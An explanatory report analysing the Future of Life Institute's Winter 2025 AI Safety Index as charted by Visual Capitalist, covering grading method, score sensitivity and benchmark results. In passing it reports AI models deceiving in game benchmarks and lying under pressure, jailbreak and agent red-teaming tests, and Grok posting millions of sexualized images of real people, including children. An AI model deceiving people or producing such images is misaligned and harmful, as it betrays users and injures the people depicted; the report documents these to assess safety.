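# Visual Capitalist's January 2026 chart of AI company safety grades

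## What the chart shows and where its numbers come from

In January 2026 Visual Capitalist, an online publisher of data graphics, released a chart by Niccolo Conte that compares major AI companies by their grades for safety practices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first. The grades come from the AI Safety Index (the Index), a report card published since December 2024 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

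The Index uses American school grades, from A+ to F. In the edition that the chart most probably draws on, which FLI released in December 2025, Anthropic ranked first with a C+. OpenAI also got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or a D-. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) covered the release and led with the absence, at every leading company, of adequate guardrails against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A ranking with Anthropic at the top is also accurate, but it shows only which companies did best in a group that mostly did badly.

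### Which edition the chart uses

Social Media Today, a trade news site, republished the chart and credited the ratings to FLI. Its article lists the six graded areas and mentions Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok among the products, but it doesn't include the grades, a full list of companies or the edition used. The edition must therefore be inferred, mainly from dates. FLI had released three editions by January 2026. The newest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), was about a month old, and the next did not appear until July.

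Readers can tell which edition the chart uses from its companies and grades. The Winter 2025 edition covers eight companies, including Alibaba Cloud, and gives none of them an overall F. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), covers seven companies, without Alibaba Cloud. It gives OpenAI a C and two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, an F. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ in both editions, so its grade doesn't distinguish them.

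The check matters because an older graphic on Voronoi, Visual Capitalist's chart platform, has much the same message. That graphic, *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report*, also ranks Anthropic first with a C+, but it gives Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades, which fits the summer edition.

The chart is no longer current. The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in July 2026. Anthropic is first again, but the order below the top three has changed, with Meta up to fourth and xAI down to seventh.

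### FLI and the eight companies

FLI describes itself as an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. According to The American Bazaar, FLI was founded in 2014 and Elon Musk was an early supporter. Musk later founded xAI, one of the companies in the Index. FLI hopes publishing the grades will give companies a reason to compete on safety, and its president, Max Tegmark, talks of a "race to the top".

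FLI also advocates on AI policy. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and control it. The Winter 2025 edition has 35 indicators (single items of evidence), including whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered FLI's own survey. A company can therefore raise its score by agreeing or cooperating with FLI, though probably only slightly. Both items belong to a group of ten indicators that supplies one sixth of the overall score, so if a grader gave all ten equal weight, the two would account for about a thirtieth of the total. The graders choose their own weights, so nobody outside the process can give an exact figure.

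FLI's staff gather the evidence, and a panel of eight outside experts reads it and grades the companies.

To choose the companies, FLI started from the ten best-performing language models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, as of October 8, 2025. Seven companies came in that way:

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the developer of Gemini.
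- xAI, Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer that appears in the summer edition under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.
- DeepSeek, also Chinese, known for its R1 model.
- Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese group Alibaba and the developer of the Qwen models.

The eighth company is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to FLI, Meta had no frontier model at the time, but FLI kept it in for one more edition because it was still investing heavily in advanced AI research.

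For the other seven, FLI names one flagship model each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GLM-4.6 from Z.ai, R1 and Qwen3-Max. FLI stopped collecting evidence on November 8, 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all released newer models before the end of the year, so the grades in the January chart rested partly on superseded products.

### The scorecard

The panel grades each company in six areas, which FLI calls domains and which accounts of the chart tend to call metrics or elements. In brief, they cover the following:

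- Risk assessment (six indicators): how rigorously the company tests its current flagship model for dangerous abilities, and how far it lets outsiders test the model or check the results.
- Current harms (seven indicators): how safely the company's models behave on standard tests today, and how well the company protects users' data, marks AI-made content and keeps others from stripping out its safeguards.
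- Safety frameworks (four indicators): the quality of the company's published policy on which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Existential safety (four indicators): how ready the company is to keep control of future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four indicators): whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit in an enforceable way, and how well it treats employees who report safety concerns.
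- Information sharing (ten indicators): how open the company is about its models, its risks and incidents, and its dealings with governments, including which voluntary commitments it has joined.

The panel's grades in the Winter 2025 edition were these:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
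|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | B | C+ | C+ | D | B- | A- |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 | B | C- | C+ | D | C+ | B |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | C+ | C | C+ | D | C- | C |
| xAI | D | 1.17 | D | F | D+ | F | D | C |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 | D+ | D | D- | F | D | C- |
| Meta | D | 1.10 | D | D+ | D+ | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 | D | D+ | F | F | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.98 | D | D+ | F | F | D+ | D+ |

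The numbers follow the US grade-point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and a B+ 3.3, and the steps continue in the same pattern down to an F at 0, so that a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and a D is 1.0. FLI uses these values as boundaries, and the printed scores show how: a company gets a letter only when its score reaches the value of that letter. This is why Anthropic's 2.67 counts as a C+ even though it is much nearer to 2.7 than to 2.3. (The web version of the scorecard gives a shorter scale with whole letters only, which cannot account for the pluses and minuses.)

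This rule matters a good deal at the top of the table. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.03 points. Since the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, another 0.18 points in any one domain would have raised it to a B-. OpenAI, at 2.31, cleared the bar for a C+ by 0.01. Both companies therefore have a C+, though their scores are 0.36 points apart in a band only 0.4 wide. At the bottom of the table, DeepSeek has a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-, with only 0.04 points between them.

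The numerical scores show gaps that letter grades or rank order alone would hide. Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 0.91 points higher than xAI, in fourth, while the five companies from xAI down are within 0.19 points of one another. Sabina Nong, who works on the Index at FLI, described "two clusters of companies" to The American Bazaar, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the first. It seems safer to read the scorecard as two clusters than as a ranking from one to eight, because a slightly harsher or kinder grade in one domain could reorder most of the second cluster.

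The Independent reported that US companies scored the best marks and Chinese companies the lowest. That is true of the top of the list and the last two places, but in the middle, the Chinese company Z.ai finished 0.02 points ahead of Meta, which is close to a tie.

FLI reports that Anthropic had the best score in every domain. The letter grades alone do not show this, because Anthropic ties with OpenAI in risk assessment and with both OpenAI and Google DeepMind in safety frameworks and existential safety. The scores behind the letters separate them, sometimes narrowly. In safety frameworks, Anthropic has 2.65, OpenAI 2.55 and Google DeepMind 2.45. Nearly a third of Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI comes from current harms, where Anthropic scored 2.43 and OpenAI 1.77, and most of the rest comes from governance and information sharing.

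The grades are also low overall. Of the 48 domain grades, eight are Fs and only five are a B- or better, all of them for Anthropic or OpenAI. The only A- went to Anthropic for information sharing, a domain that grades companies on what they disclose and the commitments they sign, not on how well their models behave. No company got above a D in existential safety.

### How republications described the Index

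ZeroHedge, a financial news site, also picked up the chart in January 2026, as did the technology magazine Bug in February. Social Media Today added its own short explanation, with a line on each of the six domains. Many people who saw the grades through the chart will have had only a summary like this, so it is worth comparing with FLI's definitions.

The first difference is that Social Media Today presents the Index as a safety review of popular AI tools, with an overall score for each "AI project", while FLI grades companies. Most of FLI's evidence concerns what the companies test, publish and promise, and only the current harms domain deals directly with how their products behave. This can affect which company looks better to someone choosing a chatbot. OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind overall, but it gets a C- in current harms and Google DeepMind gets a C.

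xAI is a starker case. Social Media Today called the chart timely because of recent reports that Grok had produced illicit images on a large scale. In the Winter 2025 edition, however, xAI is fourth of eight overall, the best placed of the second cluster, and last in current harms with an F. A reader who came to the chart because of the Grok story would find xAI ahead of four other companies and might conclude that their products are worse, which the domain grades do not support. Nor could the episode have affected any of these grades, because FLI had closed its evidence in early November.

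Some of the one-line descriptions are roughly accurate. Social Media Today describes safety frameworks as the process for identifying and addressing risk, which is close to FLI's meaning, although FLI grades the published policy and has limited means of seeing the process behind it. The line on current harms mentions two of the indicators, data security and watermarking, but omits the rest of the domain, which consists of four sets of safety tests and the protection of safeguards. Readers would therefore not learn that the panel had looked at how the models perform.

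Social Media Today describes risk assessment as efforts to make sure that nobody can manipulate a tool or use it for harm. FLI's indicators instead cover whether a company looks for dangers, and how well, for instance by testing for abilities useful in cyberattacks or paying outsiders who find flaws. A company could earn a good grade in this domain by testing thoroughly, finding something alarming and publishing the result. Its response to the danger is graded mostly in other domains.

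Of the four governance indicators, one covers the company's legal structure and three cover whistleblowing, meaning the protection of employees who report safety problems. None covers lobbying on AI rules, although Social Media Today says the panel graded it under governance. FLI puts a company's record on AI legislation under information sharing, as one of ten indicators. The mistake is understandable because FLI's one-sentence definition of the governance domain mentions "public and legislative messaging", which fits the information sharing indicators much better. FLI also cites Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, as an example of the company's governance commitments. OpenAI's C+ in governance is still not a grade for its lobbying. Its information sharing grade doesn't isolate the panel's view of its lobbying either, because that grade also reflects nine other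 indicators.

Social Media Today's description of existential safety strays furthest from FLI's definition. It says the category covers whether anyone is monitoring the project for "unexpected evolutions in programming". One of FLI's four indicators is close to this. It covers whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, while the company's own staff are using the model. The other three cover whether the company has published a credible strategy for avoiding catastrophe, does research on the problem, and supports researchers elsewhere who do. By FLI's definition, the five Fs in this column mean that five companies have shown the panel almost nothing to suggest they could control an AI system at least as capable as a person, not that they fail to monitor their software, as Social Media Today's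 description would imply. The Ds for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean that the three leaders have shown only a little more.

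## How a company's grade is calculated

In each of the six domains in the Winter 2025 edition, several experts each give a company a letter grade. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts the letters to numbers and averages them to get a domain score. The overall score is the mean of the six domain scores, which anyone can recalculate from FLI's tables. Most of the judgment comes earlier, when FLI decides what evidence to collect and the experts decide how much weight to give each piece.

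### Models and evidence

The table shows which flagship model FLI assessed for each company and which newer models missed the cutoff of November 8, 2025.

| Company | Model assessed | Newer model that came too late | Answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes |
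| xAI | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | None listed | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | None listed | No |
| DeepSeek | R1 | None listed | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3-Max | None listed | No |

The choice of model matters mainly in risk assessment and current harms. The other four domains are about the company as a whole.

Even in current harms, some of the figures are for substitute models. FLI used results from AIR-Bench, a benchmark of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. Those results cover Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air instead of GLM-4.6, and an openly released Qwen3 model from Alibaba Cloud instead of Qwen3-Max. HELM Safety, another Stanford University benchmark that FLI used, had no results for either company. The panel therefore had less evidence on these two companies than on the other six.

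FLI's staff worked mostly from public documents, such as research papers, company policies, interviews with executives and model cards (the technical summaries that companies publish with a model). They preferred companies' own documents to secondary reports, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, supplied results from its own benchmarks of the newest models. For safety research, FLI started from a list of papers by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch. The list ended in July 2025, so FLI extended it to November and added the companies it didn't cover.

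If a company does something well but doesn't disclose it, FLI will usually find no more information than it would for a company that does nothing. FLI concedes that poor transparency and poor practice are hard to tell apart. It has a fixed rule for missing information in one case. Its staff rated the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10, and gave a zero wherever they found no information.

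### The survey

To fill some of these gaps, FLI emailed the companies a 34-question survey on October 13 and gave them until October 31 to reply. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of new models inside the company, and nine about safety teams, safety frameworks and emergency plans. Most are multiple choice. Companies could skip any question, and FLI told them it planned to publish the answers in full.

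Five of the eight companies replied to the survey about their safety practices. The three that didn't, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, also ranked lowest. Not replying probably contributed to their low ranking, since replying is itself an indicator and the answers gave the panel more evidence. But a company with little to report also has less reason to reply, so the low scores and the lack of replies may have a common cause.

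Z.ai is the clearest case of a company that seems to have gained from answering the survey. It told FLI that outside testers could publish their findings after a model's release without asking for approval. According to FLI, reviewers credited Z.ai as the only company that let testers publish uncensored results. Z.ai scored 1.50 in risk assessment, against 1.18 for both xAI and Meta. That difference adds about 0.05 points to the overall score, and Z.ai finished just 0.02 ahead of Meta, so it might well have come sixth if it had ignored the survey.

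A company's answers can also reveal unflattering facts. OpenAI said that many of its internal teams were using its model before external safety tests had finished, and FLI put this on the grading sheet. FLI did not accept every answer as given. Google DeepMind ticked the option for a public whistleblowing policy and linked to Google's code of conduct, but FLI recorded on the grading sheet that the company has no such policy.

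### The panel and its discretion

Seven of the eight graders are academics: Stuart Russell and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The eighth, Sneha Revanur, is the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Li and Zeng were new to the panel. FLI says it chose the graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

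The panel received the evidence on November 10 and had until November 20 to grade it. The grading sheets are about 70 pages long. Besides the facts on each company, they contain a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and extracts from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. FLI offered these as background, not as a marking scheme.

Reviewers graded only the domains FLI assigned them based on their expertise. In each domain, they gave every company a letter grade from A+ to F and could add a short justification. FLI calculated a domain score only if at least three reviewers had graded that domain.

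To keep the letter grades consistent, FLI gave its reviewers a one-line description of each grade in each domain and let them decide on pluses and minuses. The standards are absolute, so in principle every company could get an A. But each description combines several criteria. In risk assessment, a B means robust tests with limited external review, while a D means fragmented tests with no external review. A company with robust tests and no external review fits neither description, so the reviewer has to decide which criterion matters more.

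Reviewers had the same freedom with the indicators, because FLI set no weights for them. This seems to have affected the governance grades. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and in FLI's analysis of whistleblowing policies the three leaders are nearly level, with Google DeepMind at 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7. In the panel's governance scores, however, Anthropic has 2.82, OpenAI 2.54 and Google DeepMind only 1.80. The fourth indicator, legal structure, most likely explains the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which have a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, while Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary for-profit company. Other factors may have contributed, such as OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy, but the panel seems to have given legal structure much more than a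 quarter of the weight.

Reviewers also seem to have read the grade descriptions loosely at times. FLI found no published safety framework at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and an F in that domain describes a company with no credible framework. An F is worth zero, but Z.ai scored 0.88 and the other two 0.55 each, so at least some reviewers must have given them a better grade. Z.ai's score is partly explained by the fact that reviewers credited its safety team and its policy of notifying regulators about models that exceed its risk limit. If every reviewer had given all three companies an F, Z.ai would have fallen behind Meta, and both Z.ai and DeepSeek would have an overall D- instead of a D.

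FLI acknowledges that letting experts use their judgment makes it harder to keep them consistent with one another. Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce, but they would also commit FLI to claims few experts would accept, such as that a bug bounty matters exactly as much as an independent review of a company's tests.

### Averages and rounding

Once the letters are in, the calculation is mechanical. For Anthropic, the six domain scores give:

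(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 16.04 / 6 = 2.67

A reader who has only the letters will get a different answer. Anthropic's are B, C+, C+, D, B- and A-, and on FLI's scale these are worth:

(3.0 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 1.0 + 2.7 + 3.7) / 6 = 15.0 / 6 = 2.50

The missing 0.17 points are apparently due to rounding down. FLI doesn't state this rule, but all 48 domain letters and all eight overall letters in the tables fit it. Rounding to the nearest letter would change three of the overall grades, giving Anthropic a B-, xAI a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D.

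The amount lost differs from company to company, so averaging the letter grades doesn't reliably reproduce the ranking. The averages put Z.ai fourth with 0.95 and xAI and Meta tied behind it at 0.88, but xAI is fourth on the actual scores.

### How firm the ranking is

If one of three experts grading a domain had given a company a grade one full letter higher, such as a C instead of a D, the company's domain score would rise by a third of a point and its overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.056 points.

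This amount is large compared with the gaps between companies in the lower half of the table. It is nearly three times the gap between Z.ai and Meta (0.02) and more than the gap between DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud (0.04). It also exceeds the gap between xAI and Z.ai in the printed overall scores (0.05), but that gap is about 0.057 when calculated from the domain scores, so one changed letter would leave the two companies practically level. Only Meta's lead over DeepSeek (0.08) is clearly larger.

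The top rankings are less sensitive to such changes. It would take seven, all against Anthropic, to put OpenAI first, and 17 to bring Google DeepMind down to xAI's level.

A small change in one reviewer's marks could have changed the overall letter grade of even the leading companies. If one of three reviewers had given OpenAI a B- instead of a B in one domain, OpenAI would have scored 2.29 and received a C. If one reviewer had marked Anthropic a full letter higher in one domain, it would have scored 2.73 and received a B-.

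These sums assume three graders, the minimum. FLI doesn't give the number for each domain, but it can sometimes be inferred from the scores. Every letter is worth a whole number of tenths, so the average of three letters, rounded to two decimals, has to end in 0, 3 or 7. All eight scores in current harms do, and no other domain has this pattern, so current harms probably had only three graders. In governance all eight scores end in an even digit, as they would with five graders. With five graders, changing one reviewer's grade by a full letter moves the overall score by 0.033, which is still enough to put Meta ahead of Z.ai.

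A rougher test, which doesn't depend on the number of graders, is to drop one domain at a time and average the other five. The table shows the resulting scores, with each company's rank in brackets.

| Company | Without risk assessment | Without current harms | Without safety frameworks | Without existential safety | Without governance | Without information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
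| Anthropic | 2.57 (1) | 2.72 (1) | 2.68 (1) | 2.96 (1) | 2.64 (1) | 2.46 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.17 (2) | 2.42 (2) | 2.26 (2) | 2.57 (2) | 2.26 (2) | 2.17 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.96 (3) | 2.07 (3) | 2.00 (3) | 2.26 (3) | 2.13 (3) | 2.04 (3) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4) | 1.30 (4) | 1.11 (5=) | 1.33 (4) | 1.17 (4) | 0.97 (5) |
| Z.ai | 1.04 (6) | 1.14 (5) | 1.17 (4) | 1.28 (5) | 1.13 (5) | 0.96 (6) |
| Meta | 1.08 (5) | 1.05 (6) | 0.99 (8) | 1.25 (6) | 1.06 (6) | 1.15 (4) |
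| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7) | 0.89 (7=) | 1.11 (5=) | 1.22 (7) | 0.99 (7) | 0.87 (7) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.97 (8) | 0.89 (7=) | 1.06 (7) | 1.17 (8) | 0.90 (8) | 0.86 (8) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank first, second and third in every column. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smallest, at 0.29 points, in the column that leaves out information sharing. Google DeepMind is more than 0.75 points ahead of the fourth-place company in every column.

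Meta can finish anywhere from fourth to last, depending heavily on whether safety frameworks and information sharing both count. It has the best safety framework score of the five lower companies (1.62) and the worst information sharing score of all eight (0.85). Z.ai and xAI each move by a place or two. Dropping existential safety changes no company's place, because the lower five all score between 0 and 0.40 there, but it raises every company's average. Anthropic would have a B- if either existential safety or current harms were dropped.

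FLI also chose to weight the six domains equally. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so on average a governance indicator counts for 1/24 of the overall score and an information sharing indicator for 1/60. If FLI instead weighted each domain by its number of indicators, Anthropic would score 2.86, a B-, and the top five would stay in the same order. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud would both overtake Meta, which would come last.

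The lower group changed order in the next edition, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Much had happened at the companies by then, so this doesn't prove that the December order was arbitrary, but the gaps were so small that slight changes in score were enough to alter it.

### Why the scores have no error bars

An error bar would show how much the experts disagreed about a company, but calculating one requires the individual grades or a measure of their spread. FLI publishes only the averages and keeps the individual grades confidential.

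Reviewers can disagree by quite different amounts and still produce the same average. If three people did grade current harms, xAI's 0.57 must have come from either a C- and two Fs or a D, a D- and an F. The reviewers broadly agreed if they gave the second set of grades, but the first set would mean that one thought xAI's record was mediocre and the others thought it was a failure. The standard error, a common estimate of how much an average would vary with other graders, is about 0.57 for the first set and about 0.30 for the second. Outsiders can't tell which set the reviewers gave, and scores in the middle of the scale have many more possible combinations.

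FLI doesn't give a reason for the confidentiality. One benefit is that experts can mark a company down without worrying about its reaction. FLI could probably keep that benefit while publishing the spread of grades in each domain without naming the experts.

Even then, error bars on single scores would tend to exaggerate the doubt about the order. A strict reviewer who marks every company half a letter low lowers all the scores equally, so the gaps between them don't change. The choice of panelists therefore probably affects whether Anthropic gets a C+ or a B- more than whether it comes first. Checking this would also require the individual grades, to compare each reviewer's grade for Anthropic with the same reviewer's grade for OpenAI.

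## What is measured under current harms and existential safety

Current harms and existential safety have the lowest average marks of the six domains in the Winter 2025 edition. The eight companies average 1.54 in current harms, just below safety frameworks at 1.59, and 0.55 in existential safety. The two domains need very different evidence because current harms deals mainly with released models, while existential safety deals mainly with AI systems that nobody has built yet.

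### The four benchmarks

Four of the seven current harms indicators are scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that evaluators can run on many models.

AIR-Bench consists of 5,694 rule-breaking requests in 314 categories, which range from cyberattacks and surveillance to defamation and child sexual abuse material. Evaluators give each request to the model, which should refuse. The score is the share of requests the model refuses, so a model that scores 0.90 refused nine in ten.

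A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. HELM Safety partly corrects for this, because one of its five tests, XSTest, checks how well a model balances being harmless with being helpful. The other four cover social bias, plainly dangerous requests, hostile users who try to provoke bad answers, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. In every test except the one on bias, two AI models judge the answers. OpenAI made one and Meta made the other, and the Index grades both companies.

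TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The set from the Center for AI Safety has six tests, on which lower scores are better:

- Agent Red Teaming: how easily attackers can get an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, to leak secrets or disobey its instructions.
- Virology Capabilities Test: whether the model refuses expert questions about viruses that specialists consider too dangerous to answer.
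- Humanity's Last Exam: how far the model's confidence in its answers to 2,500 difficult academic questions differs from its accuracy.
- MASK: whether the model lies under pressure, which is different from being wrong.
- Machiavelli: how much the model deceives others in text-based games.
- TextQuests: how much needless harm it does in text-based adventure games.

The table shows the results FLI gathered for each company, in order of the panel's score for the domain. It lists HarmBench, the jailbreak test within HELM Safety, separately.

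| Company | HELM Safety | HarmBench only | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 38.8 | 2.43 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 67.8 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 51.8 | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 1.67 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No result | No result | 0.79 | 0.62 | 71.3 | 1.43 |
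| Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 65.1 | 1.33 |
| Z.ai | No result | No result | 0.55 | 0.62 | 65.3 | 1.00 |
| xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 55.0 | 0.57 |

Anthropic scored highest on TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's set of benchmarks, but OpenAI's GPT-5 was slightly ahead on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. FLI's statement that Anthropic consistently scored highest across the benchmarks is therefore only partly correct.

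Every company with a HELM Safety result averages at least 0.84, but these averages hide a wide spread on HarmBench, one of the five tests. HarmBench scores run from 0.98 for GPT-5 down to 0.40 for Grok 4. All six models scored 0.92 or more on each of the other four tests, so those tests barely tell them apart. TrustLLM also barely separates the companies, with all eight scoring between 0.60 and 0.64.

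Anthropic's lead in the Center for AI Safety's set comes from three of the six tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model for attackers to manipulate and the least likely to lie under pressure. It also did far better on the virology questions, scoring 31.5 compared with 92.5 for GPT-5 and 100 for five other models. (The test's name refers to refusals, but since lower is better, the scores must be the percentage of dangerous questions a model failed to refuse.) But Claude was more deceptive in the Machiavelli games than the models from DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai, and only Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max did more harm in TextQuests.

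Reviewers were cautious about all of these numbers. One warned that benchmarks are narrow, that companies sometimes game them, and that real safety is probably worse than the scores indicate. A company can game a benchmark by training its model on similar material, which raises the score without making the model safer elsewhere. Another reviewer thought passing such tests showed little more than basic functionality.

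The grades suggest that the panel looked beyond the benchmarks. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the four, yet OpenAI's score for the domain is 0.33 lower than Google DeepMind's. Google has better watermarking, which may explain part of the gap. Reports of users who developed psychosis or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots may explain more of it. No indicator in this edition covered such cases, but FLI recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent them and "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". It also asked Google DeepMind to do more about psychological harm, so these cases can't be the whole explanation. If only three people graded the domain, as the scores suggest, one reviewer who marked OpenAI a full letter lower would account for the gap.

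### Fine-tuning, watermarks and user data

The other three indicators concern what a company does with its models and its users' data.

One measure covers fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, which can remove the model's safeguards. If customers fine-tune a model on the company's own platform, the company can keep its safety filters in place. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of the flagship models that FLI assessed, without any protection against tampering. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba Cloud had published weights only for less powerful models. FLI lists no published weights for Anthropic, which allowed fine-tuning only of an older, smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service.

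Publishing weights counts against a company here but in its favor in two other places. The privacy indicator covers whether people can run a powerful model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their data. In existential safety, FLI lists published weights as a form of support for outside researchers, though two reviewers questioned whether that was right for the most advanced models. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether Meta gained or lost overall by publishing Llama 4 Maverick.

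Watermarking means marking AI-made text or images so that people can identify them later. Google's system, SynthID, does this for both, but in November 2025 only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers could use the detector. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but held it back, partly because people could tamper with it and partly because it might stigmatize non-native English speakers. The company's images carry metadata about their origin, but anyone can remove it. Meta labels realistic images made with its Meta AI assistant. The three Chinese companies have to follow a national standard on labeling AI-made content, and reviewers gave them credit for this. FLI found no text or image watermarking at xAI.

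All eight companies use their customers' conversations to train models unless the customer opts out or has a business account that the company exempts. Alibaba offers no way to opt out. Until August 2025 Anthropic was the exception, training on a conversation only if the user had agreed or its systems had flagged the conversation for breaking its rules. It then changed the terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, whose users must now switch off a setting called "Help improve Claude" to keep their conversations out of training. According to FLI, the change contributed to a lower score for Anthropic in this domain. One reviewer worries that other people could later extract sensitive details from a model trained on such conversations.

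### Grok's images and what an average conceals

FLI ranked xAI fourth overall despite its F in current harms. A few weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok caused one of the largest scandals over AI-made images.

Grok has a public account on X, xAI's social network, where users can ask it to alter photographs. On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to undress real people, including children, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

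The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of these images were sexualized. The Times used AI models to sort 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The center took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which comes to about three million across X. The center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children, and its definition covers people in underwear or swimwear.

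The estimate for children is much less precise. The nonprofit found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as the minimum number of images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, and the nonprofit's definition is probably wider than the legal one in many countries.

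X first responded on January 4 by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On January 8 it limited image generation to paying users, and a week later it said that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues noted that these limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. In March three teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had used their photographs to produce child sexual abuse material. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform in June. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by late January. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. The EU began to apply a ban on AI "nudification"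 tools in December.

The evidence that the panel's F predicted all this is mixed. The four benchmarks test how language models respond to written requests, and none involves editing a photograph. The nearest thing to a warning was on AIR-Bench, where Grok 4 refused only 51% of requests in the group that includes child sexual abuse material. But DeepSeek's R1 refused 54%, and DeepSeek got a D+ for the domain. Much of the harm also came from the product around the model, which a benchmark that tests only the model would miss. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, pointed out that earlier nudifying tools had never been so easy to use or had such a large platform behind them.

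Even if the panel had known about the images, xAI's overall grade would barely have reflected the problem. If every reviewer had given xAI an F in current harms, its score in the domain would have fallen from 0.57 to zero and its overall score from 1.17 to 1.08. It would have come sixth instead of fourth, still with a D and ahead of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. A domain score can't go below zero, so the current harms domain can't lower a company's overall grade any further, however much damage its product does.

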